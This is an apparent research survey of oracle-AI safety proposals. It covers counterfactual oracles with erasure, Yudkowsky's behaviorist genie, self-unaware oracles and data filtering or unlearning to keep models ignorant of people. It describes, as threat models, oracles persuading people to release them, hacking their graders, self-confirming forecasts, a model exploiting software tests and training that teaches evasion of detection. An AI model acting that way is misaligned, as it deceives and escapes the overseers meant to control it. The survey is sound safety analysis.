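People also pass information about themselves into the system by choosing among versions. Choosing one version out of 1,024 conveys at most ten bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10), while a million yes-or-no ratings in the training signal could convey up to a million. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that selection by people is a weaker pressure than training on their judgements. But ten bits are enough to pick out the one version whose flaws the engineers can't see, and engineers who rewrite the code after each failure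 can pass on far more.

Developers could limit this by deciding in advance how many versions to train, letting the grader choose among them, and having humans audit only the chosen version. If that version failed the audit, they would have to abandon expensive work or make changes and audit again, which would restart the selection they had tried to avoid.

METR describes a similar concern about ordinary AI development. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because repeated training could have taught them to avoid detection. METR says outside evaluators cannot settle this by testing a finished model just before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

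### Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie

Another approach would be to design the system itself to avoid modelling humans, as in Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie". In Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an AI that pursues limited goals set by its user, so unlike an oracle it may act on the world. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist kind as an AI prevented from modelling minds in more detail than a list of permitted models allows. The restriction covers other AI systems as well as people, and also limits what the genie can learn about itself. The genie could still understand material objects and technology extremely well.

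The restriction is meant to stop the genie from manipulating its programmers and from creating simulated beings that can suffer. It should also make it harder for the genie to improve itself, and keep it from modelling distant superintelligences, which might influence it in the way Christiano feared.

The genie would need a test for which computations might be persons, which Arbital calls a nonperson predicate. The test may reject a harmless computation by mistake, but must never approve one that is a person. Rejecting everything would satisfy this rule but leave the genie unable to think, so the test must also approve enough computations for useful work. It has to cover every hypothesis the genie might consider and leave no loopholes. For example, it would have to catch a simulated person split into thousands of small calculations that each look harmless. A second test would have to do the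 same for every subprogram and every change the genie might make to itself. Nobody knows how to write either test. Counting contacts between beads clearly creates no person, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a detailed simulation of a brain does.

The list of permitted human models is easier to imagine. A genie designing a footbridge could treat pedestrians as weights that cross at a steady pace. This might be too simple if people adjust their steps when the bridge sways, so the programmers could add a rule for that without describing what anyone thinks. As an exception, the list could allow a better model of some of the programmers' own intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. A reader commenting on the conversation that Bensinger published suggested a system that could handle physical tasks of any difficulty but understand people only as well as a five-year-old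 does. These limits would hold only if something stopped the genie from learning more.

Arbital's proposal therefore also requires a reliable way to tell whenever the genie tries to model a human, including when it models something people partly influence, such as traffic or the price of steel. The probes described above fall far short of this. In Arbital's example, a genie starts work on a new area of human modelling every second, and a person checks each one. If 5% of those 86,400 daily checks missed a forbidden model, 4,320 would get through each day. Modelling distant civilisations might be easier to block. Since there are no visible aliens, leaving them out should not damage the rest of the genie's model of the world, whereas people affect most of what an engineer needs to know.

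The restrictions would also have to be reflectively stable, meaning they survive when the genie changes its own design. Suppose a genie rewrites its planning program to make it faster. The check for human models slows the program and never improves a plan, so the genie has a reason to leave it out. It might also keep the check in its own code but write a separate program without one. Arbital calls such restrictions epistemic exclusions, because they forbid the genie to think about certain subjects, even when doing so would make its beliefs more accurate.

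The alternative is an AI that uses known algorithms and can't improve itself. Its programmers would choose each kind of model it uses, so it would have little ability to model people. They would mainly have to prevent models of people from forming elsewhere in the system. Developers can freeze a trained oracle so that it doesn't change itself, but they don't know what algorithms it has learned.

According to Arbital, even a successful behaviorist genie would need most of the other work on making AI systems controllable. A commenter below the entry doubts that the restriction would make this work much easier. They find it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people, and suspect that such a system would have a deeper fault that would eventually cause trouble in some other way. If so, keeping an oracle ignorant of people would not make up for a lack of control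 over its goals.

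## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

An oracle that knows nothing about people can't forecast an election or the price of steel, because both depend on what people decide. For such questions, developers could let the oracle learn about people and try to remove its reason to influence them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The paper pessimistically assumes that the oracle is superintelligent and that at least one of the answers it could give would lead people to release it from confinement.

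### How erasure works

Suppose the authorities ask how many lorries will cross a bridge next month. After the oracle answers, a random device hides the answer one time in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event. When it happens, a computer stores the answer where nobody can see it, a grader counts the lorries at the end of the month, and the oracle receives a score for accuracy. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before the authorities read the answer.

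If E is the erasure event, the reward is:

reward = I(E) × S(answer, outcome)

Here I(E) is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a score that rises as the answer gets closer to the outcome. Let o be the answer, F the number of lorries and ε the chance of erasure. The expected reward is then:

ε × (expected S(o, F) given E) + (1 − ε) × 0

An answer adds nothing to the expected score when people read it, whatever it says, and ε is fixed, so the best answer is the one with the highest expected score given E. Nobody reads the answer when E happens, so o can't change F.

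For example, S could be −(F − o)². If m is the expected number of lorries given E, the expected score is −(variance of F given E) − (o − m)². The oracle can affect only the last term, which is highest when o = m. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 1,000 lorries would cross if nobody saw a forecast. A forecast of zero could still lead the authorities to close the bridge, but the closure would no longer improve the oracle's score. When the computer hid the answer, the bridge would stay open and the same forecast would score −1,000,000.

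With an erasure chance of one in a hundred, the grader scores about 100 of every 10,000 answers, so the oracle learns slowly. Developers can speed this up by having each draw cover several questions. If each of 10,000 draws covers 50 forecasts, there are still about 100 erasures, but they yield about 5,000 scores.

People cannot use the erased answers, even if one was an accurate flood warning. Someone also has to find out what happened, so the grader can score a forecast about a medical treatment only if doctors later test the treatment without having seen the forecast.

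In machine learning terms, this is ordinary training on labelled examples, except that chance decides which questions become examples. Christiano describes a similar method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any question may become a training question, and the system answers before the draw. If it can't predict the draw, the scored answers are a fair sample of all its answers. This avoids the problem of the folding oracle, whose results on short chains were little evidence about long ones. But a sample of 100 can easily miss a rare failure. If one answer in 10,000 were disastrous, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including one.

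A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* worries that giving a zero to every answer people read, even an excellent one, could confuse a system that learns from its rewards. Another suggests that developers skip the training update in those rounds.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An ordinary oracle is scored after people read its answer, so it may have several accurate forecasts to choose from. Suppose a theatre has a 40% chance of closing this year. If the oracle forecasts 40%, the theatre's patrons carry on and the chance stays at 40%. If it forecasts 95%, they stop buying season tickets and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are self-confirming, meaning they are accurate once people have read them.

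The table gives the average penalty for each forecast. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the theatre closes and 0 if it stays open.

| Forecast chance of closure | Average penalty if people read the forecast | Average penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

If people read the forecast before the grader scores it, the oracle does best with a forecast that ruins the theatre, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The oracle does best by forecasting 40% when the grader scores only answers that are erased before anyone reads them.

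Training won't necessarily produce an oracle that exploits this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that a system might simply learn to report its own estimate of the probability. It would not favour either of the two forecasts, and reporting an estimate is simpler than calculating which forecast would score highest.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the company made its original profit, which was between 0 and 25. A published forecast changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

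For a company that would make 6 without a forecast, the network learns to predict 6. Publishing this forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Across all 26 companies, the counterfactual forecasts are too low by 3.75 on average once people have read them. The forecasts still influence the companies, although the network is not rewarded for this. Such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so its users have to work out for themselves what difference the answer will make.

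### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle. People read all its answers, but it can only choose from a list of answers they believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of 32 companies. The oracle might still get the most reward by persuading someone to release it, but a choice among 32 names carries only five bits of information, which gives it very little room to persuade anyone.

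Suppose the question is which company's shares will rise most next week. If L is the number of companies on the list and r is the final rank of the one the oracle chose, the reward could be:

R = (L − r) / (L − 1)

Choosing the best performer earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0. Since people hear the answer before the week ends, self-confirming answers are possible again. If investors rush to buy whichever company the oracle names, the oracle can name almost any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

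A short list is also hard to extend safely, because two harmless messages can combine into a harmful one. People who trust any five-bit message might ask two oracles for five bits each, to choose among 1,024 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this method only if people can check and reward the first message before they ask for the second. For the same reason, each oracle must optimise only the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several questions.

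They suggest that a low-bandwidth oracle could even help with matters of opinion, such as which research project to fund. People would fund the project it chose and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They allow this assessment to be entirely subjective, so the oracle can earn more reward by predicting what will impress the people judging it. Making it choose from a list limits how it can influence them, but doesn't reduce the benefit of modelling them.

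### Oracles that overlook their own effects

A counterfactual oracle's model of the world may include the fact that its answers affect people. Two other proposals are meant to keep that fact out of an oracle's reasoning.

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) describes a hypothetical oracle that is certain its actions have no effect on the world or on its own internal state. Philosophers call something epiphenomenal if it has causes but no effects. The oracle can still reason about the consequences of everyone else's actions. It writes correct answers because that is its goal, and it doesn't expect anybody to react to them.

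The proposal is mainly meant to stop escapes that don't depend on what the answers say. Suppose the oracle accidentally takes over thousands of computers on the internet, and they send it the result of a calculation it needed. It can't conclude that it caused this, so it looks for another explanation, probably that a similar AI exists somewhere. It therefore has no reason to take over computers on purpose. SilentCal notes that a counterfactual oracle lacks this protection, because its reward doesn't limit how it finds an answer.

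The epiphenomenal oracle's answers could still be dangerous. It would try to predict the effects of the other AI's answers, including self-fulfilling ones, so SilentCal thinks developers would need a separate safeguard such as erasure. SilentCal also describes the idea as "likely wrong" and says it can't work in a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever succeeds. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning works roughly this way.

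In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steve Byrnes proposes an oracle whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs a famous AI, and even read that AI's source code, without concluding that it is that AI. People would ask it for the most likely future in which someone discovers a cure for cancer, and then try the treatment it described.

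If the treatment worked, stories about the oracle would fill the news and enter its data. If the oracle were next asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico will find a cure by consulting their oracle. Its answer would depend on its guess about that oracle's answer. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to produce a manipulative answer, but suggests asking for a cure discovered by people who have no access to AI oracles.

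A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knows how to build one. A system can often predict the world better if it models its own effect on it, so training could well produce a system that does. Byrnes presented the proposal as brainstorming, and after the discussion he corrected one of his three examples of self-unaware systems.

### Predicting voters without trying to sway them

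All four designs allow the oracle to model people, and most of their interesting uses require it. If the authorities ask a counterfactual oracle who will win an election, its score depends on how well it models what voters want, how they react to scandals and who will stay at home. Byrnes's oracle would learn from the whole internet.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* offers a way to separate this use of information from manipulation. A causal influence diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For an ordinary oracle that forecasts elections, the diagram would include these chains:

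- voters' opinions → result → score
- voters' opinions → polls → forecast → score
- forecast → voters' reactions → result → score

The oracle has an incentive to respond to voters' opinions, because the best forecast changes when opinions change. It also has an incentive to control the result, because its forecast can affect the result and the result affects its score.

Erasure removes the incentive to control the result. When the computer hides the forecast, voters can't react to it, so no arrow leads from the forecast to their reactions. When people read the forecast, they may react and change the result, but the score is always zero, so no arrow leads from the result to the score. The incentive to respond to voters' opinions remains, because opinions still determine the result in the rounds the grader scores.

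A counterfactual oracle can therefore have a strong incentive to model humans but no incentive to manipulate them. This would not reassure Kumar and Garrabrant, who distrust the human model itself. An overseer who saw the oracle predicting what voters would do still could not easily tell what the prediction was for.

The oracle may even end up predicting its supervisors, because the design doesn't require the outcome to come from an instrument. When the computer hides an answer, a team of people could answer the same question, and a program could measure how close the two answers are. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that people may safely read the question to produce the label, as long as they don't see the oracle's answer.

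This would let the oracle answer questions that no instrument can settle, such as which of two transit designs is fairer. However, the team is then the target process, so the oracle scores best by imitating the team's judgments, mistakes included. Erasure does remove the oracle's incentive to persuade its judges, because the team never sees any invented statistics or reassuring pages of calculation that could sway it.

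### Whether the grader is out of reach

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the system that scores it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, objects that this system is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argues that making the system hard to hack leads back to the old problem of building a secure box.

One reply is that a very simple grader gives the oracle little to exploit. A computer could store the answer in memory with minimal processing, wait for the outcome and subtract one from the other. Subtraction has no obvious loophole, unlike the faulty program that scored folded chains or the software tests that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited.

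The exchange then turned to what training might produce. As with the folding oracle, a system that aims for accurate answers and one that aims for a good recorded score can look the same in training. Even a system that aims for accuracy could make its answers more accurate by changing the outcome, for instance by breaking out of its box and closing the theatre. Developers would need an oracle that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does. The participant who had defended the simple grader called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and conceded that the problem was harder than he had thought.

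Erasure also makes tampering harder to notice. A critic in the discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that the only answers that earn rewards are the ones people have promised not to look at. The critic thinks the design depends on out-engineering a superintelligence. Someone replies by questioning whether any AI safety proposal avoids that problem.

The same discussion raises the possibility that the oracle will by chance write a message that persuades someone to release it, since it tries many poor answers early in training and people read 99% of them. The reply is that such a message would be extraordinarily unlikely, and that nothing in training makes it more likely. This seems right for an oracle that starts from random outputs, but it is less reassuring for one that has already learned to write from human text, which contains a lot of persuasion.

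The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its current question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, which announced the design, a reader imagines an oracle that gives the same dangerous answer to every question until somebody reads it. Armstrong replies that each episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that maximises its reward within an episode would gain nothing by doing this. When the reader asks whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice", Armstrong answers that developers choose the reward and can limit it to one episode. The trained system may not adopt the same limit, however. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says training would plausibly produce an oracle with this limit by default, but that nobody can yet test for this or guarantee it.

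### Repeated questions and other oracles

If the computer erases an answer that people badly want, they may ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle could predict that people will read the second oracle's answer after an erasure. The outcome the first oracle has to predict would then depend on the second oracle's answer.

A reader of *Oracle paper* suggests that the oracle could instead assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replies that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which every answer disappears. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, three in a row will be erased only one time in a million, and people who saw that happen would probably behave very strangely. He would rather make erasure rarer, so that people are less tempted to ask again. They may still do so unintentionally,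 because the answer to a reworded or closely related question can reveal much of what the erased answer contained.

Rival firms can create the same problem without anyone repeating a question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case where OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own forecast is hidden but the other firm's is almost certainly public.

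The formula from the company experiment shows what could happen if investors react to either oracle in the same way. Without a forecast, the company would earn 6. If the first oracle expects the second to publish 6, its best forecast is 7.8. The second oracle's best response is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the first's best response to that is about 9.53. The forecasts settle only at 10.5, the self-confirming figure that erasure was supposed to avoid. This happens because each oracle has to predict the other's influence, even though it gains nothing from its own.

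The firms could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts disappear together. The scored outcomes would then come from a world without either forecast, and both oracles would do best by answering 6. But rival firms would have to coordinate every erasure, and a third forecaster that didn't take part could bring the problem back.

Other AI systems could also interfere with the score. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an oracle that expects a hostile AI or government to seize control of its training signal before the grader scores its answer. The oracle might then give whatever answer the future controller would reward, including one that helps the controller take over.

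A more thorough remedy would be to have the oracle predict what would happen in a world without oracles. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, people in that world might respond to an important question by building an oracle, so the prediction would also have to rule out building one. The imagined world would then differ so much from the real one that some answers would be of little use. Developers also couldn't train the oracle to do this with Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposed method. That method relies on hiding an answer and observing what happens, and developers can't observe a world where oracles are impossible.

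## Keeping information about people out of training

Erasure does not limit what an oracle learns about people. Developers who distrust any model of humans, even one the oracle gains nothing by using, would have to keep information about people out of training or remove it afterwards. Their options, from most to least severe, are to train the oracle only in generated worlds, train it only on science and mathematics, filter human topics out of ordinary text, or train it on everything and then try to make it forget.

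### Generated worlds and scientific problems

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. They did not test this. Training would use only the states of the generated world and the scores given to the oracle's output. For example, a program might scatter rivers and building materials over random landscapes and score the oracle's bridges by the weight they carry.

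The program still reveals something about its programmers. If every load is the size of a lorry and every deck is wide enough for two lorries, the oracle could learn something about what its designers want to move around. More abstract tasks reveal less, but Kumar and Garrabrant think even puzzles contain information about the people who set them, especially puzzles chosen to stand in for problems that people care about. An oracle trained this way would also not know any human language, so someone would have to translate each real question into the terms of the generated world, by hand or with another system that doesn't model humans.

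STEM AI, a scheme Hubinger described in 2020, would allow more information about the real world into training. Developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, such as proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure that it wasn't modelling anything else.

Hubinger doubted that this restriction would be enough, because a system that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another system that doesn't. An oracle asked to design a controller for a bridge's dampers might write a learning program, which could then learn about pedestrians from the way the bridge moves. As possible remedies, he suggested preventing the system from forming any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or limiting any such search to the current answer. He hoped that both would be easier without human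 models, since modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself. Both also depend on much better tools for inspecting a system than current probes.

How much a STEM AI learns about people depends on the form of its training data. A textbook contains far more information about people than a table of measured protein structures, because its author has tried to anticipate what students will misunderstand. Scientific papers include arguments meant to persuade reviewers, and computer code includes English names and comments in which programmers apologise for shortcuts. Even if developers kept only the formulas, the notation would still reflect what people find easy to read, and the choice of theorems would reflect what they find interesting.

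A model can learn about a subject from small traces scattered across its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. An oracle trained on scientific papers might similarly learn about people from a few sentences in each paper.

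### Filtering dangerous biology

Developers who want an oracle to read ordinary text could remove only the documents about people. The main experiments with this kind of filtering have removed narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens of text.

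Their filter started with a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. The stricter version removed every training document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The reviewing program used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

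O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version of the test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on this version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though not as low as models that had been given a safeguard after training. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

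The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could continue for longer. They think finding good training material might be harder, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

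Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Likewise, an oracle that had never read about bridge inspectors could learn that the inspector dislikes slender piers if a single sentence in a question mentioned it.

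Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberate errors about biology to the final stage of training, and these often increased the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological ideas to guess better. Developers might have the same problem if they filtered out information about people and replaced it with invented accounts.

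### Filtering single words

Removing a whole document also removes the harmless text in it. Rathi and Radford compared this with removing individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Their filter had to recognise whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and distinguish a virus that infects people from one that infects computers. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

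The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. One filtered model, asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

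The filter worked better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in a prompt. Filtering also became much less effective when they introduced mistakes by flipping a small share of the filter's labels at random. They could compensate for a poor filter by removing more text, but the models then got worse at everything else.

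The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford therefore think the filtered models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. So an oracle trained without psychology might recognise a passage about people as unlike anything it had trained on, even if it couldn't understand the passage.

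### Filtering text about AI systems

Developers might worry most about text that describes how people train and test AI, since an oracle can learn about its own supervisors from it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their filter also removed unfavourable descriptions of other non-human intelligent beings, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000. In total, it flagged 9.3% of the text in the main stage of training.

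They then gave both models thousands of short scenarios, each with a safe option and a harmful one that would help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues left the original data unfiltered and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. The model then chose the harmful option on 9% of the article questions and 6% of the textbook questions. The second figure is more informative because none of the added documents was written to match the textbook questions. Adding the documents and also filtering the data gave about the same result.

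These tests measured the models' choices, not whether the filtered model knew less about the people who train AI. By design, the filter left basic facts about AI in place. The results suggest that removing information may be a weak way to change how an oracle behaves.

### Why people are harder to filter than pathogens

Filtering had worked for biology, but other researchers had found it less reliable for toxic language. Models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

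Much of the information an oracle would need to predict its judges is not precise in this way. A model can learn from almost any collection of letters, reviews or news reports that people trust confident prose, even if no document states it. A keyword filter for biology can include "pathogen", which rarely appears outside the field, but a filter for human psychology would need words such as "want", "believe" and "said", which appear in all kinds of writing.

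Suppose developers have 100 million documents and a filter that removes 99% of the documents it targets. If it targets a topic that appears in 1% of the documents, it misses 10,000, or about one in 10,000 of the documents left. If it targets human thoughts and wishes, and these appear in 80% of the documents, it misses 800,000. Even if the filter removes nothing by mistake, those 800,000 make up almost 4% of the documents left, and the developers lose nearly four fifths of their data.

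Filtering by token would keep more of the text but leave other clues about people. For example, a filter could remove the words about fright from the sentence "The bridge swayed, which frightened pedestrians, so the engineers added dampers". The oracle would still learn that engineers spend money to stop a bridge from swaying, even when it is in no danger of falling.

A filter also has to separate its target from subjects that overlap with it. The token filter did some damage where medicine overlaps with biology. Human behaviour overlaps with economics, traffic engineering, medicine and the design of anything that people use, so a filter for it would either damage those subjects or leave a good deal of information about people in them.

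### Removing knowledge after training

The mildest option is unlearning, in which developers train the model on all the data and remove the unwanted knowledge afterwards. A common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the finished model a little further to push its internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, while keeping the activity as it was on other text. Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, similarly pushes the model's activity on unwanted text away from its original pattern.

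Neither method reliably erases the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid existing safeguards of this kind. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed 13 times as much medical text to recover from the removal of medical tokens as to recover from RMU.

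This matters for an oracle even if nobody attacks it, because training it later on people's ratings would reward it for recovering any information about people that it has lost.

One advantage of circuit breaking over filtering is that it often kept models from using dangerous information even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack. But none of the models withstood further training on the subject followed by questions with the answer in the prompt.

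Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed unwanted knowledge during training instead of afterwards. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

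| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppression increased the amount of text needed about twentyfold, while adding RMU to a filtered model increased it by only 50%. Suppression damaged the model's knowledge of biology only slightly more than filtering alone did. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's training text.

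All these figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to answer questions about medicine. The models also differed in size and subject, so the experiments don't show how much text a filtered oracle would need before it could predict a judge.

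Suppression would also put text about people back into the oracle's training, to make the oracle worse at predicting it. If a programmer got a plus or minus sign wrong, the training would teach the oracle about people instead.

### Christiano's objections to hiding information

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano concluded that this whole approach probably wasn't a good way to prevent judge prediction. He had already described two ways in which judge prediction could be easier to learn than honest answering, and he considered how hiding information would affect each.

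An oracle might predict what people would say by reusing a model of them that it already has. Hiding all information about people would solve this problem completely, because the oracle would have no such model to reuse. In practice, Christiano expects some information to leak, and the leaked information may not help the oracle answer honestly. Suppose an oracle learns from old bridge drawings that people like symmetry. This helps it guess whether a judge will approve of a design, but not whether the bridge is sound. Training might then produce a policy somewhere between answering honestly and predicting what people would say. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but said it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

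In the other, the system learns about people from the answers it trains on. The oracle that represents a garden as a mass of tiny moving parts has never read anything about humans. Its developers show it 10,000 videos of gardens, each labelled with the number of trees a person counted. From these counts it can learn how people distinguish trees from bushes, and that they leave out a tree hidden behind a wall. It can then predict a person's count without working out how many trees there are. Filtering the rest of the data doesn't prevent this, because the labels show how people see the world.

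The filtering experiments offer a rough comparison for the amount of text in the labels. At 20 tokens each, 10,000 answers would total 200,000 tokens, twice as many as Glarou and Jaggi's larger model needed to recover from document filtering. This compares only the amount of text, since answers about gardens differ in content from essays on psychology.

This problem depends on people writing the answers. An oracle that only folds chains of beads, and is graded by a program, never has to learn how anyone describes the world. Hiding information about people is therefore more promising for an oracle with no human judges, but such an oracle can't learn from its scores how to answer in human terms.

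Christiano also objects more generally that hiding information relies on "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once an attacker discovers how the system works. A cipher that depends on a secret method has this weakness. A good cipher remains secure even if everyone knows the method, because it also uses a secret key that would take far too much computing to guess. Facts about people are more like the secret method, since they don't change between training runs and the oracle gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. Christiano thinks this is a problem for any attempt to benefit from avoiding human models, but particularly for hiding information.

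He sometimes hopes instead to involve other machine learning systems in the training process, making it too complicated for the oracle to predict. He compares this to having a secret key, or more computing power than the attacker. Developers could in principle make these other systems more capable as the oracle improved, but they can't keep producing new facts about human nature to hide.

Christiano concedes that hiding information would break the specific arguments in his two earlier posts about why honesty is hard to train. He wrote that if every other approach failed, he might return to those arguments and look for other ways around them, but that he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

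### Training an oracle against a second model

Readers of Christiano's post discussed whether developers could make a system ignorant of people even if information about them kept reaching it. One pointed to designs in which an AI forgets a fact however often someone tells it, and linked to *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*. *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* considers a set of possible worlds and a set of permitted policies, which are rules that give the AI's action, or the probability of each action, in every world. The AI uses the best permitted policy. For an oracle, developers might permit only policies that give the same answers whatever people are like. But they would first need to describe the different ways people could be, and decide which parts of the world count as facts about people.

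Another comment describes designs of this kind as a contest between two models. A second model, the adversary, reads the internal activity that the oracle produces while working on a question and tries to extract a fact X that the oracle isn't supposed to have learned. Developers then train the oracle to make the adversary fail. If even a strong adversary can't find X, they have some reason to think the activity doesn't contain it.

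This works if the adversary can learn X only from the oracle. Suppose X is the result of a coin toss that the adversary can't see. The adversary would be right half the time by guessing, so if it is right 75% of the time, the oracle's activity must contain information about the toss.

Unlike the result of a coin toss, a fact about human nature is the same every time, so the adversary can memorise it. Suppose X is the answer to the question "Do people overlook a chair hidden behind a sofa?" To train the adversary to recognise X in the oracle's activity, the developers ask it the question many times and correct its mistakes. It soon learns to answer yes, and would still do so if they replaced the oracle's activity with random numbers. Its success is then no evidence about the oracle, and the oracle can't learn to defeat it, because the answer is stored in the adversary.

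Mutual information has the same problem. X has only one possible value, so the oracle's activity carries zero bits of information about it, even if the oracle contains a complete theory of human psychology.

The contest could still work for facts that differ between two judges, if developers tossed a coin before each training run to choose the judge and the adversary had to guess which one they used. But each run provides only one toss, so developers would need many runs. They would also learn nothing about habits the two judges share.

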